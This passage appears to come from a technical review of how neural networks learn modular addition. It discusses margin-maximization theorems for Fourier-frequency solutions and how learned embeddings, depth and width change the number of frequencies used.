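In the transformers described so far, each token has a learned embedding. A network with one-hot inputs instead receives each number as a list of p entries, with a 1 in that number's position and 0 elsewhere, and its first layer of neurons acts on this list directly. In *Grokking Modular Arithmetic*, Gromov (2023) constructed weights for such a network, using neurons that square their input. Each neuron has one frequency, and together the neurons cover all the frequencies.

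Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization*, proved that this kind of solution has the largest possible margin. The margin is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one, for the worst pair of inputs and for weights of a fixed total size. A short calculation shows why the best solution uses every frequency. Suppose that p is odd and that the network divides a fixed total amplitude of 1 among its frequencies in shares α_k. Its lead over the wrong answer at offset d is then

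Σ_k α_k·(1 − cos(w_k d)).

For every frequency, 1 − cos(w_k d) averages p/(p−1) over the p − 1 wrong answers. The average lead is therefore p/(p−1) however the network divides its amplitude among frequencies, and the smallest lead cannot exceed this average. The smallest lead equals the average only if all wrong answers have the same score, which requires the amplitude to be divided equally among all frequencies.

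The assumption of a fixed total amplitude depends on how one measures the size of the weights. Morwani and colleagues limit the sum of the cubes of the neurons' norms, which amounts to limiting the total amplitude because the output of a squaring neuron grows with the cube of its norm. For ReLU neurons with one-hot inputs, the output grows with the square of the norm, so ordinary weight decay has the same effect.

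Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of any number of inputs, for prime p and neurons that raise their input to a power equal to that number. For two inputs, the largest margin is

γ = 4 / (6^(3/2)·(p−1)·√p),

and 4(p−1) neurons are enough to reach it. For p = 113 that is 448 neurons. The mod-113 model has 512, so a lack of neurons is probably not what limits it to five frequencies.

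The experiments match the theory. Li and colleagues trained a network with 2,944 neurons to add four numbers mod 47, and the neurons spread almost uniformly over all 23 frequencies. The ReLU network that He and colleagues trained mod 23 covered all 11 frequencies.

Using every frequency does not always give perfectly clean logits. If squaring neurons have the same input weights for a and b, each frequency contributes cos²(w_k(a−b)/2)·cos(w_k(a+b−c)), which equals

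½·cos(w_k(a+b−c)) + ¼·cos(w_k(2a−c)) + ¼·cos(w_k(2b−c)).

Summing each term over all frequencies gives a spike at one candidate answer c, plus a constant. The logits therefore have a main spike at c = a+b and two spikes half as high at c = 2a and c = 2b. He et al. call this pattern a "flawed indicator". The network still answers correctly because the main spike is the highest.

### Learned embeddings and depth

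McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs with 1,024 neurons per layer at moduli from 59 to 66 to test what reduces the number of frequencies. With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, the networks learned about p/2 frequencies. Adding either a learned embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a small fraction of that. These networks had no attention, so attention cannot be the reason that transformers use few frequencies.

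They do not know why the change occurs, and their theorem does not explain it, because a network with all frequencies would have the larger margin. A rough calculation suggests that weight decay may be responsible. Suppose each frequency has its own part of every weight matrix, and its amplitude is the product of the sizes of those parts. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squares of these sizes. With L matrices, the smallest penalty for an amplitude α is then proportional to α^(2/L). For L = 2, the penalty is proportional to the amplitude, so dividing the same total amplitude among more frequencies does not change the penalty. For L = 3 or more, the penalty is smaller when the same total is concentrated in a few frequencies.

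The table applies this to p = 113. It shows the relative penalty for a fixed lead over the best wrong answer, with equal weights on the frequencies. Values are comparable only within a column.

| Frequencies used | Two matrices | Three matrices | Four matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 647 | 75 | 25 |
| The 5 of the mod-113 model | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| All 56 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 7.5 |

A one-hot network with one hidden layer has two matrices, and its weight penalty is half as large with all 56 frequencies as with five. A learned embedding adds a third matrix, which makes the penalty smaller with five frequencies. Adding another hidden layer increases this advantage. The calculation correctly predicts that both additions favor fewer frequencies, but it ignores the unwanted waves that ReLU neurons produce. It also compares finished solutions without showing that training finds the one with the smallest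 penalty. Training one-hot and embedded networks with the same architecture but different kinds of weight penalty would test the calculation.

Depth still has a small effect once the network has a learned embedding. McCracken and colleagues found slightly fewer frequencies with each additional layer in almost all training settings, yet the deeper networks had lower losses and larger margins. The researchers attribute this to neurons in later layers repeating the first layer's computation, which strengthens the right answer as redundancy does in an error-correcting code. The two-layer transformers of Nanda and colleagues average 3.8 frequencies, which is not clearly different from the average of 4.0 for the one-layer networks with the same modulus, and their losses are higher.

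### Wider embeddings and wider hidden layers

Making a network wider can raise or lower the number of frequencies, depending on which part grows. Ding and colleagues kept p at 59 and the hidden layers at 100 neurons, and found that more frequencies survived as they increased the embedding dimension from 16 to 128. They compare frequencies to species and embedding dimensions to resources, with more resources supporting more species.

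McCracken and colleagues instead increased the number of hidden neurons from 128 to about 8,200 at p = 91, and found fewer frequencies in the wider networks. The result was similar whether they trained on small batches or on all pairs at once. This suggests that not every kind of width increases the number of frequencies.

The two findings are compatible, but neither study explains both. Random starting weights may be one reason the embedding has an effect. The initial power at each frequency is a sum of 2d squared random numbers, where d is the embedding dimension, so it typically varies between frequencies by a fraction 1/√d, which is 25% for d = 16 and 9% for d = 128. The frequencies therefore start with more similar power in a wide embedding, and the second-strongest frequency was more likely to survive when its initial power was close to that of the strongest.

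With more neurons in the hidden layer, each frequency can have a larger group of neurons whose phases are spread more evenly. The unwanted waves then cancel better, so the network may need fewer extra frequencies to compensate for errors in the others. Both explanations are speculative. The two studies also used different optimisers, weight decay and numbers of hidden layers, and neither varied both widths in the same network.
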